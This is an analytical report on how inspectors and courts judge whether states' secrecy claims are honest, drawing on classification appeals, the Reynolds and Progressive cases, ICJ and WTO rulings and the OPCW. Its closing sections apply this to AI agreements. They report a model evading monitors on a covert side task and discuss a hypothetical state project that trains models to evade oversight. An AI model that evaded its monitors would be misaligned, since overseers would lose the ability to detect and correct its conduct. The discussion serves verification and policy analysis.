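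From 1996 to 2019, the panel ruled on 3,168 documents and released three in four at least in part, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). The rate varies widely from year to year. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) reports that the panel completely upheld the agency for 7% of documents in the 2017 fiscal year. Two years later, the figure was 47%.

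| Financial years | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Secrecy upheld in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |

The figures don't show that three-quarters of American secrecy claims are false. Many of the documents are decades old, so the agency may have been right when it first classified them. When the panel released only part of a document, it agreed with the agency about the rest. The figures also don't separate agencies that were hiding something from those that were overcautious.

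The larger problem is that the panel sees only the claims that somebody contests. Suppose agencies make 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unfounded, and experienced researchers challenge 40 of the claims, including 30 of the unfounded ones. A perfect panel would reverse 75% of the claims before it, although 95% of all claims were sound. Real appeals also come largely from experienced researchers. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that three researchers had filed 820 of the 1,195 pending appeals, and that appeals routinely took more than ten years. The panel's overall reversal rate depends a good deal on who appeals and which documents they seek. Between 2015 and 2019, the panel released at least part of 93% of the documents sought by one of the three, Peter Pesavento, but only 69% of those sought by another, William Burr.

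The panel also chooses which appeals to hear first and gives weight to those that raise new issues. Many of its cases don't involve a considered refusal. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supports the panel, reported in August 2026 that more than half of the 1,200-plus waiting appeals were filed because an agency had missed a deadline (ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026)).

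Selection can also hide bad claims, because people appeal only over documents they suspect exist. In 2026 the panel upheld two refusals by the CIA to confirm or deny that it held any relevant records, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. The reversal rate therefore can't serve as the missing figure for honest withholding in the worked example. It does show that officials who must defend a claim to colleagues from other agencies often turn out to have withheld more than they needed to.

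### The bomber report

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the leading American case on military secrets, shows how hard it is to call a secrecy claim false even after the document is public. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying disclosure would seriously hamper national security, but offered to let the widows question the surviving crew about anything unclassified.

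The trial judge ordered the government to let him read the report privately. It refused, and he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed him without reading the report. It held that the circumstances showed a "reasonable possibility" that military secrets were involved, and that the widows had weakened their case by turning down the offer of crew testimony. The widows settled for 75% of the original award.

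One engineer's daughter obtained the declassified report in 2000. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher told the Senate that the report contained no state secrets and that the executive branch had misled the Court (Fisher, in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (2005) also says the papers reveal no military secrets.

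The families went back to court and lost. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the Third Circuit held that the Air Force's statement had a truthful reading, because it could reasonably cover the workings of the B-29 as well as the secret equipment. The court also noted that the report named the electronics squadron and said the mission needed an aircraft able to fly at 20,000 feet or above. It wrote that, fifty years later, it was nearly impossible to know which such details would have interested a Soviet spy.

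This ruling doesn't vindicate the original claim, because the families lost for failing to prove fraud on the court, which requires "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence". Fisher's criticism still holds, because a judge could have read the report in private, released the account of the crash, and withheld the squadron and the altitude. The case also shows why vague claims are so safe to make. The Air Force had objected to releasing any information about the plane's "operation or performance", which almost any accident report contains.

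### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. This was a genuine information-hazard claim, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory then wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it (Parker 2009, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, also described the secret in a letter. The Justice Department dropped the case one day after a Madison newspaper printed Hansen's letter in full (The Harvard Crimson, *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*). The magazine published Morland's article that November.

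Parker writes that Hansen had disclosed the secret of the bomb, while Christianson, in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, says that none of the articles had the technical detail needed to design a weapon. Both can be right, because the article conveyed a dangerous general idea, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, without the detailed data that would have made it a data hazard. The government had a sincere reason to worry, but the physicists had shown that an injunction against one magazine couldn't stop the spread of an idea that a patient reader could work out in a library.

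By suing, the government also revealed that Morland had got something right. According to *H-BOMB SCIENTISTS SUSPECTED OF LEAKS*, a press report from the time, government lawyers told the court that some of the secret documents they had filed in the case were more sensitive than the article. A state that defends a true claim may have to give an explanation more dangerous than the information it is protecting. An honest state could therefore refuse to explain itself, and to outsiders it would look much the same as a state that had no explanation.

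### Signs of pretext

A sign of pretext is useful only if violators show it more often than honest states, and the bigger the difference, the more useful it is. If 80% of violators among the 37 withholding sites discussed earlier refused every alternative the inspectors offered, and only 20% of honest states did, the chance of a breach at a site that refused everything would be 60%, up from 27% across all 37. A second sign that appeared in half of violators and a quarter of honest states would raise it to 75%, but only if the two signs were independent. They often aren't, since a state that fears an air attack may show several at once. Inspectors can use this method but not these numbers, because nobody has measured the rates for real states.

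The strongest sign of a false claim is probably that the state refuses every alternative form of access. A state worried only about the hazard it names loses little by accepting access that removes that hazard. Brazil let inspectors see the pipes around its covered centrifuges, whereas North Korea never allowed sampling at its waste sites on any terms. But interwar Britain would also have refused every alternative, because the secret was the very fact inspectors wanted to establish. Inspectors should ask the state what danger would remain under each proposal. If the answer is also secret, they should offer to let someone trusted by both sides hear it.

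A claim may also cover far more than the stated hazard. Contamination couldn't explain why Iran withheld the design of its Isfahan enrichment plant, for example. Honest officials also overreach, from haste or from fear that a rival will piece together harmless fragments, which was the Third Circuit's point about the squadron and the altitude. The remedy is to ask for a reason for each room or passage. American agencies already face a similar rule when they want to keep an old document secret because a treaty forbids its release. They must cite the specific section, and the appeals panel adds in its guidance that the exemption is "not to be used to hide treaty violations".

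Timing is weaker evidence. A claim looks more suspicious if the state first makes it after inspectors have found a discrepancy, as North Korea did when it called the waste sites military. But governments often don't examine old files until somebody asks for them. Nelson Mandela's government, for example, objected to the Project Coast hearing late but probably in good faith. New dangers also arise, and Iran could hardly have complained about the American reward for nuclear information before the United States offered it. Inspectors can check whether the hazard is new or whether the state had tolerated it for years without complaint.

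Delay also raises suspicion, especially if staff remove or burn papers in the meantime, as they did in Iraq. But the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to clear papers from offices, and a missile factory with nothing to hide about chemicals would do so. Inspectors can tell the cases apart by whether the state can later account for what it moved, for example by letting one inspector look through the boxes under supervision.

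Changing reasons can also be a sign of a false claim, particularly when the state adds conditions unrelated to the hazard, as Iran did over sanctions. Even if the hazards are all real, they are probably not the whole reason for a refusal if the state won't say that removing them would end it. A state can answer this suspicion by stating in advance what would change its mind and then keeping its word.

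By 2002 Iraq had shown nearly all of these signs, yet it had no stockpile of banned weapons. The signs are therefore a better reason to review a claim than to find the state guilty. If reviewers looked only at suspicious claims, violators would soon learn how to appear cooperative, so reviewers should also pick some claims at random from states that have given no cause for suspicion.

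## Who has ruled on disputed secrecy claims so far?

Few international bodies have ruled on a government's claim that it must keep something secret, and most of those that have are courts and trade panels. In arms control, the clearest decision is still from 1993, when the IAEA's board insisted on access to two North Korean sites despite their military status. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the Confidentiality Commission nor the OPCW's Executive Council appears to have decided such a dispute, though both might seem suited to it.

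### The Confidentiality Commission

The Confidentiality Commission has 20 members, four from each of five regions. The OPCW's member states appoint them for two years, and they serve as individuals, not government representatives. Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), the Commission first offers the parties mediation. If that fails, it may hold a hearing to establish the facts. The parties may also agree to conciliation, in which a panel recommends a settlement, or to arbitration, in which a panel decides. Each side may name one of the panel's five members. The Commission can't force a state into arbitration. The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) only updated cross-references.

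The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague that helps run arbitrations, acts as the Commission's registry. The Commission asked for an outside registry at the start. Its members warned in the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997) that using the OPCW's own legal office could look like a conflict of interest whenever the OPCW was a party to a dispute.

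Nobody brought a dispute to the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission in its first 19 years, according to an OPCW notice of May 2016. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, announced a mock conciliation and arbitration for members to practise on, and referred to real disputes only as a possibility.

Some complaints may have ended before reaching the Commission, so the lack of cases doesn't prove that nobody had a grievance. Under the OPCW's (2019) confidentiality policy, the director-general first investigates an alleged leak. A state that is unhappy with the resulting report may turn to the Commission only after consultations have failed.

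### Could it hear a complaint of too much secrecy?

The Commission exists mainly to deal with leaks. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, gives it the job of considering breaches of confidentiality that involve both a member state and the organisation. The OPCW's confidentiality policy counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, whatever the intention or consequences. A state that complained of excessive secrecy would be making the opposite accusation.

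Such a complaint could still reach the Commission. A 1997 OPCW decision allows the Executive Council to refer other "disputes relating to confidentiality" to the Commission, and two states can bring such a dispute by agreement. The quoted phrase is broad enough to cover a claim that a state has abused its right to secrecy. The accuser could also point out that the annex lets states protect secrets only if they still demonstrate compliance.

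But whichever route the accuser takes, the OPCW procedures require a description of the "alleged infringement of obligations concerning the protection of confidential information". A complaint that a state has withheld too much alleges excessive protection, which doesn't fit that description. The Council could probably refer the complaint anyway, but the Commission would have to interpret its own rules loosely to hear it.

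The Commission would also have little power over confidential information. It can require the parties to produce documents, and it meets in private, but it may appoint an expert to study a state's confidential information only if that state consents. Each state sets the classification of the information it supplies, and under the OPCW policy nobody may lower or remove that classification without the state's written consent.

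The state's control over classification does limited harm to verification. A document's classification determines only how people must handle it, and every member is entitled to see the other members' declarations, however secret they are. Overclassification therefore mainly keeps facts from the public. Secrecy threatens verification at an earlier stage, when a state declines to show something to inspectors at all.

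Article IX of the treaty, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, offers a more natural route for that problem than the Commission. A member can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member, which has ten days to reply. If the answer is inadequate, the Council may have the director-general assemble a group of experts to examine the available information and report on the facts. The experts can tell the Council that the state's explanation doesn't fit the evidence, but they can't compel the state to produce more information.

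### The Executive Council's vote

*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets the Executive Council block a challenge inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The Council cannot block a request because the site is sensitive. Blocking requires 31 votes, three-quarters of all 41 members, so absences and abstentions help the state that requested the inspection. Neither that state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them do not vote to block it.

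The Council would be better placed to rule on secrecy when it reviews a completed inspection, because it would then have the inspectors' report, including their assessment of how much access the state gave. It must consider whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection. Both may take part in the review. The Council could find that the state had closed too many rooms or offered too little evidence to make up for it.

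No member requested a challenge inspection between the treaty's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Council has therefore had no request to vote on, and no inspected state has tested what the managed-access rules mean by "necessary".

Governments have preferred improvised missions, such as those to Syria and to Britain after the Salisbury poisoning. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* quotes a Ukrainian request that the OPCW work towards a new investigative mechanism. A challenge inspection might not have suited Ukraine's complaint, which was about attacks rather than a hidden factory. The treaty also has a procedure for investigating alleged use, but no member had requested that either.

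Challenge inspections may become harder to request the longer they go unused. Bertha (2021) argues in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the first one will attract more political attention and higher expectations as time passes. An inconclusive result could then damage the whole procedure. Some states have also neglected basic preparations. By the end of May 2025, 51 of them hadn't designated the point of entry at which the deadlines for access start, according to the OPCW.

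### A judge alone with the documents

The most detailed ruling on how to examine a state's secrets comes from a criminal court. In 1997 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was trying Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, for crimes against Muslim civilians in central Bosnia. The prosecutor wanted military records from Croatia, which had supported his side in the war. Croatia replied that only it could decide what its national security required.

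In October 1997 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber quashed the subpoenas a judge had addressed to Croatia and its defence minister, because the tribunal could not threaten a state with a penalty. But it held that the tribunal could issue binding orders to states, provided that each order identified specific documents, explained their relevance and allowed enough time to comply.

The judges rejected a blanket right to withhold documents on security grounds. The tribunal tried crimes committed in war, so much of the best evidence was bound to be military. If a state could withhold all of it by citing security, the tribunal could hardly function. The same argument applies to an inspectorate that monitors weapons programmes.

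The Appeals Chamber suggested a procedure for states acting in good faith:

- The state submits the documents to a single judge, who examines them in private and without the other side present.
- The judge returns anything irrelevant, and no copy enters the tribunal's files.
- The state may black out parts of the relevant documents, but a senior official must explain the redactions in a sworn statement.
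- In exceptional cases, the state may keep back one or two documents that are very sensitive and barely relevant. The responsible minister must swear to having read each one, describe its contents, and give reasons for thinking it unimportant and for withholding it.

The last provision makes a named person answerable for each refusal. A minister who lies about a document risks exposure when somebody finds it, and an unsigned reference to "security" carries no such risk. But the judge has to trust the minister's account of a document the judge hasn't read.

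The tribunal couldn't punish a state that defied an order. It could only find that the state had failed to cooperate, then report that finding to the UN Security Council. Croatia kept withholding much of its archive until after President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999 and a new government took office. By then the trial was almost over, and in March 2000 the judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in prison.

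The archives turned out to help the defence. Blaškić's lawyers submitted thousands of pages of new material on appeal, and in 2004 the Appeals Chamber reversed most of the convictions and cut his sentence to nine years, partly because of legal errors at the trial. A judge who had assumed that the missing records proved Blaškić's guilt would have been wrong, because the state withholding them had different interests from his.

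### What the Rome Statute gives back to states

Governments negotiated the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the permanent International Criminal Court, in 1998, the year after the Blaškić ruling. Its Article 72 also allows private hearings but gives states more control. It applies whenever disclosure would, "in the opinion of that State", harm its national security.

The state must first try to agree on a solution with the court, such as a summary, a redacted copy, a different source or a closed hearing. If the state still refuses, it must give specific reasons, unless those reasons would reveal the secret. That exception is sometimes justified, as the US government's court filings on the hydrogen bomb showed, but it also lets a dishonest state avoid explaining itself.

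When a state refuses the court's request for cooperation on these grounds, the judges can't order it to hand over the evidence. They can ask for more consultations. If they conclude that the state is breaking its obligations, they can refer the matter to the court's member states, or to the Security Council if the Council referred the case. They may also infer that a fact did or didn't exist. If the court can get the information without the state's cooperation, for instance because a witness already has it, the judges may order its disclosure.

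Article 72 does not specify which side the inference should favour, so it could favour the accused. Such an inference would have suited the Blaškić case, where uncertainty caused by Croatia's refusal should have counted against the prosecution, if it counted at all. An inspectorate would rarely face this difficulty, because the state withholding the evidence is normally the one under suspicion.

### The International Court of Justice

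The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has less power over documents. It can call on a government to produce a document and can take "formal note" of any refusal, but its statute doesn't specify what should follow.

The International Court of Justice faced a refusal on secrecy grounds in its first case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain sued Albania, which replied that the ships had entered its waters to intimidate it. The court asked Britain for the naval orders for the voyage, known as XCU. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses wouldn't answer questions about the orders.

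In its 1949 judgment, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal to produce the naval orders beyond what the events supported. It looked at how the ships had behaved and held that their passage was lawful. This was cautious but defensible. Every navy keeps its orders secret, so the refusal was weak evidence of what these orders contained. However, the court could have offered to read them in private before deciding the point without them.

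The court treated Albania's silence about the mines differently. Albania controlled the coast and Britain couldn't investigate there, so the judges allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Naval experts appointed by the court visited the coast, tested what a lookout could have seen, and concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The judges relied on these tests and other evidence, not on Albania's silence alone, to find that Albania must have known about the minefield. They held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

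In 2007 the court had a chance to go further in a case where Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed Yugoslavia's army during the war, but had only copies with passages blacked out. Serbia said these were military secrets and that the Yugoslavia tribunal had agreed to protect them.

The ICJ refused to request the full minutes, partly because Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the tribunal's trials. It said it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions, but it didn't announce any. It then held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and to punish those responsible, but that Bosnia hadn't proved Serbia directed the killing. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that the minutes could have helped answer that question.

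The dissent's argument is stronger. The court could have asked for the minutes without assuming anything about their contents, and plentiful evidence on other points couldn't replace records of what the leadership had discussed. The majority may have worried about conflicting with another tribunal's confidentiality order, but it could have explored a closed hearing first.

The case also shows a risk of private review. Serbia had given the minutes to the tribunal's prosecutor under protective measures of the kind that the Blaškić ruling encouraged. The promise of secrecy helped the tribunal get the minutes, but it later helped Serbia withhold them from another court. Florence Hartmann, a former spokeswoman for the prosecutor, alleged that Serbia had sought protection for that purpose. In 2009, the tribunal fined her for contempt because she had disclosed confidential decisions about the minutes.

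### Clauses that let a state judge for itself

A security exception is self-judging if only the state invoking it may assess its use. This depends partly on whether the treaty allows measures that "are necessary" for security or measures that the state "considers necessary".

The ICJ relied on this difference in its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's case against the United States over attacks on Nicaraguan territory and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. A commercial treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. Because the treaty lacked the words "it considers", the court decided for itself whether the US measures were necessary, and it ruled against the United States.

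The United States had already withdrawn from the case. It said this was partly because much of its evidence came from sensitive intelligence, which it wouldn't show to a court that included two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. This objection to particular readers wasn't frivolous during the Cold War. But the United States had also lost a ruling on whether the court could hear the case, so secrecy was not its only reason for leaving. It later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment.

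Courts can review a refusal even when a treaty lets a state judge the security risk for itself. A treaty between France and Djibouti let either country refuse legal assistance if it thought that helping might harm its security. Djibouti asked for the French file on Bernard Borrel, a French judge who had died there in 1995. France refused because material from its intelligence services appeared throughout the file. In 2008 the ICJ held that France had wide discretion but had to use it in good faith, and accepted the French explanation without reading the file.

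The court still found that France had breached the treaty, because France hadn't given adequate reasons for the refusal in its letter to Djibouti. France didn't have to hand over anything. The judgment shows that a duty to give reasons can be enforceable even where the state largely decides for itself whether to withhold. It also shows how easily a state can meet the good-faith test, since the judges accepted France's word that no part of the file was separable.

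The World Trade Organization (WTO) examined a similar clause in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia invoked a security exception for action that a state "considers necessary" in wartime or another emergency in international relations. It argued that no panel could review its decision, and the United States, which wasn't a party to the dispute, argued the same.

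In April 2019 the panel rejected that view. It held that an outsider could determine whether an emergency existed and whether the state had acted during it. The state could judge its own security interests and what it needed to do to protect them, but it had to act in good faith. It had to describe the interests well enough to show that they were real, and its measures had to be a plausible response to the emergency. The state had to explain more if the situation was further from war.

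Russia won under this test. It had been reluctant even to name the emergency, but the panel could establish from public sources, including UN resolutions, that Russia's relations with Ukraine had collapsed in 2014, so it didn't need to read any secret documents. The case is therefore an incomplete guide to arms control, where often only the state withholding the disputed fact knows it.

A neighbouring clause in the same trade agreement is more relevant to secrecy claims because it lets a state withhold information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests". The clause doesn't require a war or another emergency that a panel could check, and the panel in the Russian case didn't rule on it. A panel could probably still test whether a state refused in good faith, but it would have little else to examine.

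The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both kinds of wording. Paragraph 41 of its inspection rules allows measures that "are necessary" for national security. Under the reasoning in the Nicaraguan case, an outside judge could review that necessity. The OPCW annex lets a state protect confidentiality with whatever measures it deems necessary, as long as it still shows that it is complying with the treaty. Under the 2019 reasoning, the state would have wide freedom to choose those measures, but outsiders could still decide whether it had met its obligations.

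A good ruling doesn't guarantee compliance. In December 2022 several WTO panels rejected American security defences for tariffs on steel and aluminium and for labelling rules on goods from Hong Kong. The United States kept the rulings from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments.

### Drawing conclusions from a refusal

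An *adverse inference* is a conclusion a judge draws against a party because it withheld evidence. The Appellate Body explained the idea in unusual detail in *Canada – Aircraft* in August 1999. Brazil claimed that a Canadian state lender was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada for details of the financing for one airline, Atlantic Southeast. Canada refused, saying the panel's special procedures for business secrets didn't protect the information well enough.

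The panel declined to infer that the financing was a subsidy, and Brazil appealed. The Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to supply the information, even though Brazil hadn't yet made out its case. Otherwise, a government could defeat a complaint by withholding the evidence. If a government refused to supply information, a panel could draw an adverse inference, which the Appellate Body regarded as an ordinary part of finding facts, not a punishment.

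It nevertheless let the panel's decision stand, because a panel may choose whether to infer that the missing details would have hurt Canada's case. Its members added that they might well have drawn that inference in the panel's place. Canada therefore defeated that part of the complaint even though it had broken its duty to provide the information. Brazil could still bring a new case.

Canada's refusal was stronger evidence than Britain's in the Corfu Channel case, because the WTO panel had offered to handle the information confidentially. That offer removed at least some of the innocent reasons for silence. The ICJ had asked for the naval orders without arranging a comparable safeguard.

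None of the judges and panellists in these cases had read the disputed material when they ruled.

| Case | What the state withheld | Who saw it | Consequence of refusing | Did the state hand it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel*, 1949 | British naval orders | Nobody on the court | No inference against Britain | No |
| *Nicaragua v. United States*, 1986 | American intelligence | Nobody on the court | The court ruled on the other evidence | No |
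| *Blaškić*, 1997 | Croatian military records | The tribunal and the defence, in large part only after Croatia's change of government | Possible report to the Security Council | Largely too late for the trial |
| *Canada – Aircraft*, 1999 | Terms of an airline's financing | Nobody on the panel | An inference was allowed, but the panel drew none | No |
| *Bosnia v. Serbia*, 2007 | Parts of defence council minutes | The Yugoslavia tribunal, but not the ICJ | No order and no stated inference | Not to the ICJ |
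| *Djibouti v. France*, 2008 | A criminal investigation file | French officials only | The court accepted the refusal but faulted France for not giving reasons | No, and the court didn't require it |
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, 2019 | A full account of the emergency | Nobody on the panel | The panel used public facts, and Russia won | No |

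## What would states try to withhold under an AI agreement?

The secrets in those cases, such as naval orders and the terms of an airline's financing, wouldn't have taught anyone to build a weapon. Some records of an AI project might come close to teaching that. Other records of the same project would be harmless for almost anyone to have, but could show whether the project is what the state says it is.

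### Six kinds of material

Nobody has measured the harms in this table, so the ratings are judgments.

| Material | Harm if published | Harm if inspectors see it | Value as evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Severe and permanent, since anyone with enough chips could run or retrain the model | Severe if someone copies them, small if inspectors only test the model on the state's machines | High for what the model can do, low for why the state built it |
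| Training methods and code | Severe if they make models much more capable | High, because an expert can remember an idea | Very high under a ban on research, moderate under a limit on training size |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Severe for transcripts with working instructions, usually small for scores | Moderate for transcripts, small for scores | High if they show what the state knew and what it did next |
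| Unfixed software vulnerabilities | High until the software's maintainers fix them | High if the inspectors' government might exploit them | Low |
| Computing logs | Moderate, since locations help attackers and fine detail may hint at methods | Small for totals, larger for detailed traces | High for the size of a training run, low for its purpose |
| Purpose, budget and staffing | Small, apart from risks to named staff | Small | Moderate alone, high when inspectors can compare it with the logs |

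Several of these materials can be split into a dangerous part and a useful part. When evaluators test whether a model can help make a pathogen, the transcripts may contain a working protocol, but an inspector mainly needs the score, the date and the decision that followed. The score can still be an idea hazard if a rival could learn from it that something is possible, but that is a stronger reason to withhold it from the public than from an inspector.

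Software vulnerabilities differ from the other information states might withhold because most of the danger passes once they are fixed. A team that tests a model's hacking ability may finish with a list of unfixed flaws in widely used software. Inspectors would learn little about the team's intentions from the list, since attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. They would learn more from a record of when the team reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. A state could provide that record after the maintainers had fixed the flaws.

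Computing logs are the easiest to check independently among the six kinds of information that states might withhold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them, whereas the methods that rely on people need little new technology. Early inspectors would therefore depend heavily on what staff told them and on ordinary office records, which a state has little reason to call hazardous.

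### A project on models that evade monitoring

AI companies use software to monitor their models, and they need to know whether a model could evade it. In one test, Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention, and the model did significantly better than earlier ones. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expected that more training could raise the score further. An evaluator who wanted to find the upper limit would therefore train a model to evade monitors, as would a government that wanted a model its rivals couldn't monitor.

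Suppose a state that is party to an agreement limiting AI development registers a project as exempt research. It sets aside 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days and says it will train 20 versions of an existing model. Inspectors ask for the training records. The state refuses because the records amount to instructions for building AI that escapes oversight, which it says makes them too hazardous to share even with inspectors.

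Part of the claim is true. Transcripts of successful evasions, the scoring rule that rewarded them and the weights of the finished models could all help someone defeat a monitor, perhaps including the inspectorate's own. But five other records would do more to separate research from development:

- *What happened to the weights.* A research team would lock up or delete its evasive models. A development team would use them as the starting point for another model, or put them to work.
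- *General ability before and after training.* Research on evasion has no need to make a model much better at mathematics, programming or AI research.
- *The makeup of the training data.* Inspectors need the share that concerned evasion, by category, and can do without the examples.
- *Who received the results.* A defensive project should have sent something to the people who build monitors, and the monitors should have improved.
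- *The research plan.* A plan that predates the training and sets out what the team would measure is harder to invent afterwards, particularly if the state lodged a copy with the inspectorate.

A check on computing totals would also be informative. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each version trains on 10 billion tokens, one version takes 6 × 10²¹ operations and all 20 take 1.2 × 10²³. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. The declared training would use less than 3% of the capacity the state had set aside.

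The other 97% might have an innocent explanation, since the team must run its models many times to learn how often monitors catch them. Inspectors could ask how many test runs the team made and how long they were, then check whether those runs account for the 97%, and the answers wouldn't teach anyone to evade a monitor.

So the state could answer most of the inspectors' questions without revealing any evasion techniques. Refusing to provide any of these records would be much more suspicious than refusing to provide transcripts.

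Relying on the safer records creates two problems. Budgets, plans and distribution lists are easier to forge than a working training run, so inspectors would have to compare them with power readings and interviews. The more serious problem arises if an agreement bans new training methods as well as large training runs. The breach may then consist of a page of code, which no staffing list or power meter would reveal. The best evidence would be the dangerous idea itself, and the inspectors would have to find someone the state would allow to read it.

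### What existing AI rules let people withhold

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely and, with some exceptions, research on systems not yet available for use.

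The evasion project could qualify under all three provisions. Paragraph 41 of the chemical weapons inspection rules at least requires a security measure to be necessary, while the convention requires only that the activity be related to security. A state that relied on the exemption would not need to claim that the information was hazardous, because it would have no obligation to share it with anyone.

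Rules for companies are stricter. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so a company can't avoid addressing these risks by never releasing a model.

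The duty to keep the full text makes a false justification risky, because an investigator may later compare the full and redacted versions. But the redaction clause doesn't appoint anyone to make that comparison routinely. The clause also requires a company to justify a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. This has the same weakness as the Rome Statute's exception, because a company can say that an explanation would reveal the secret.

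The European Union goes further by giving a regulator the full text. Its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models. They publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

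The report to the AI Office may contain redactions only if national security laws require them. A government outside the EU could therefore keep a company's test results from European regulators by classifying them. The AI Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the AI Office would have no right to a report on a state's own evasion project.

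### The MIRI draft agreement

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a much more intrusive agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10²³. A technical body would act as the inspectorate, under an Executive Council whose first two members would be the United States and China.

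Before a run above 10²² operations begins, the state must give the technical body access to all the training code and data. The staff read them under supervision, and a log records the access. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. If the state doesn't provide enough access, the technical body can refuse permission. Similarly, if the technical body can't get sufficient assurance about how a state is using chips that are already running, the state must switch them off.

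These two rules deal with many hazard claims without anyone having to decide whether the claim is honest, because a state that chooses to keep its secret can't train the model. They work only for activity that the technical body knows about and that is large enough to need approval.

Scher and colleagues rely on people for the rest. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, although the researcher's own government may sit in. Auditors may work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and the evasion project fits that description well. States must protect whistleblowers who report violations in good faith, treat any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them as void, and offer them and their families asylum. These protections can help expose false claims because an insider often knows whether the official reason for secrecy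 is true. The draft doesn't specify whether whistleblowers may bring the hazardous records with them.

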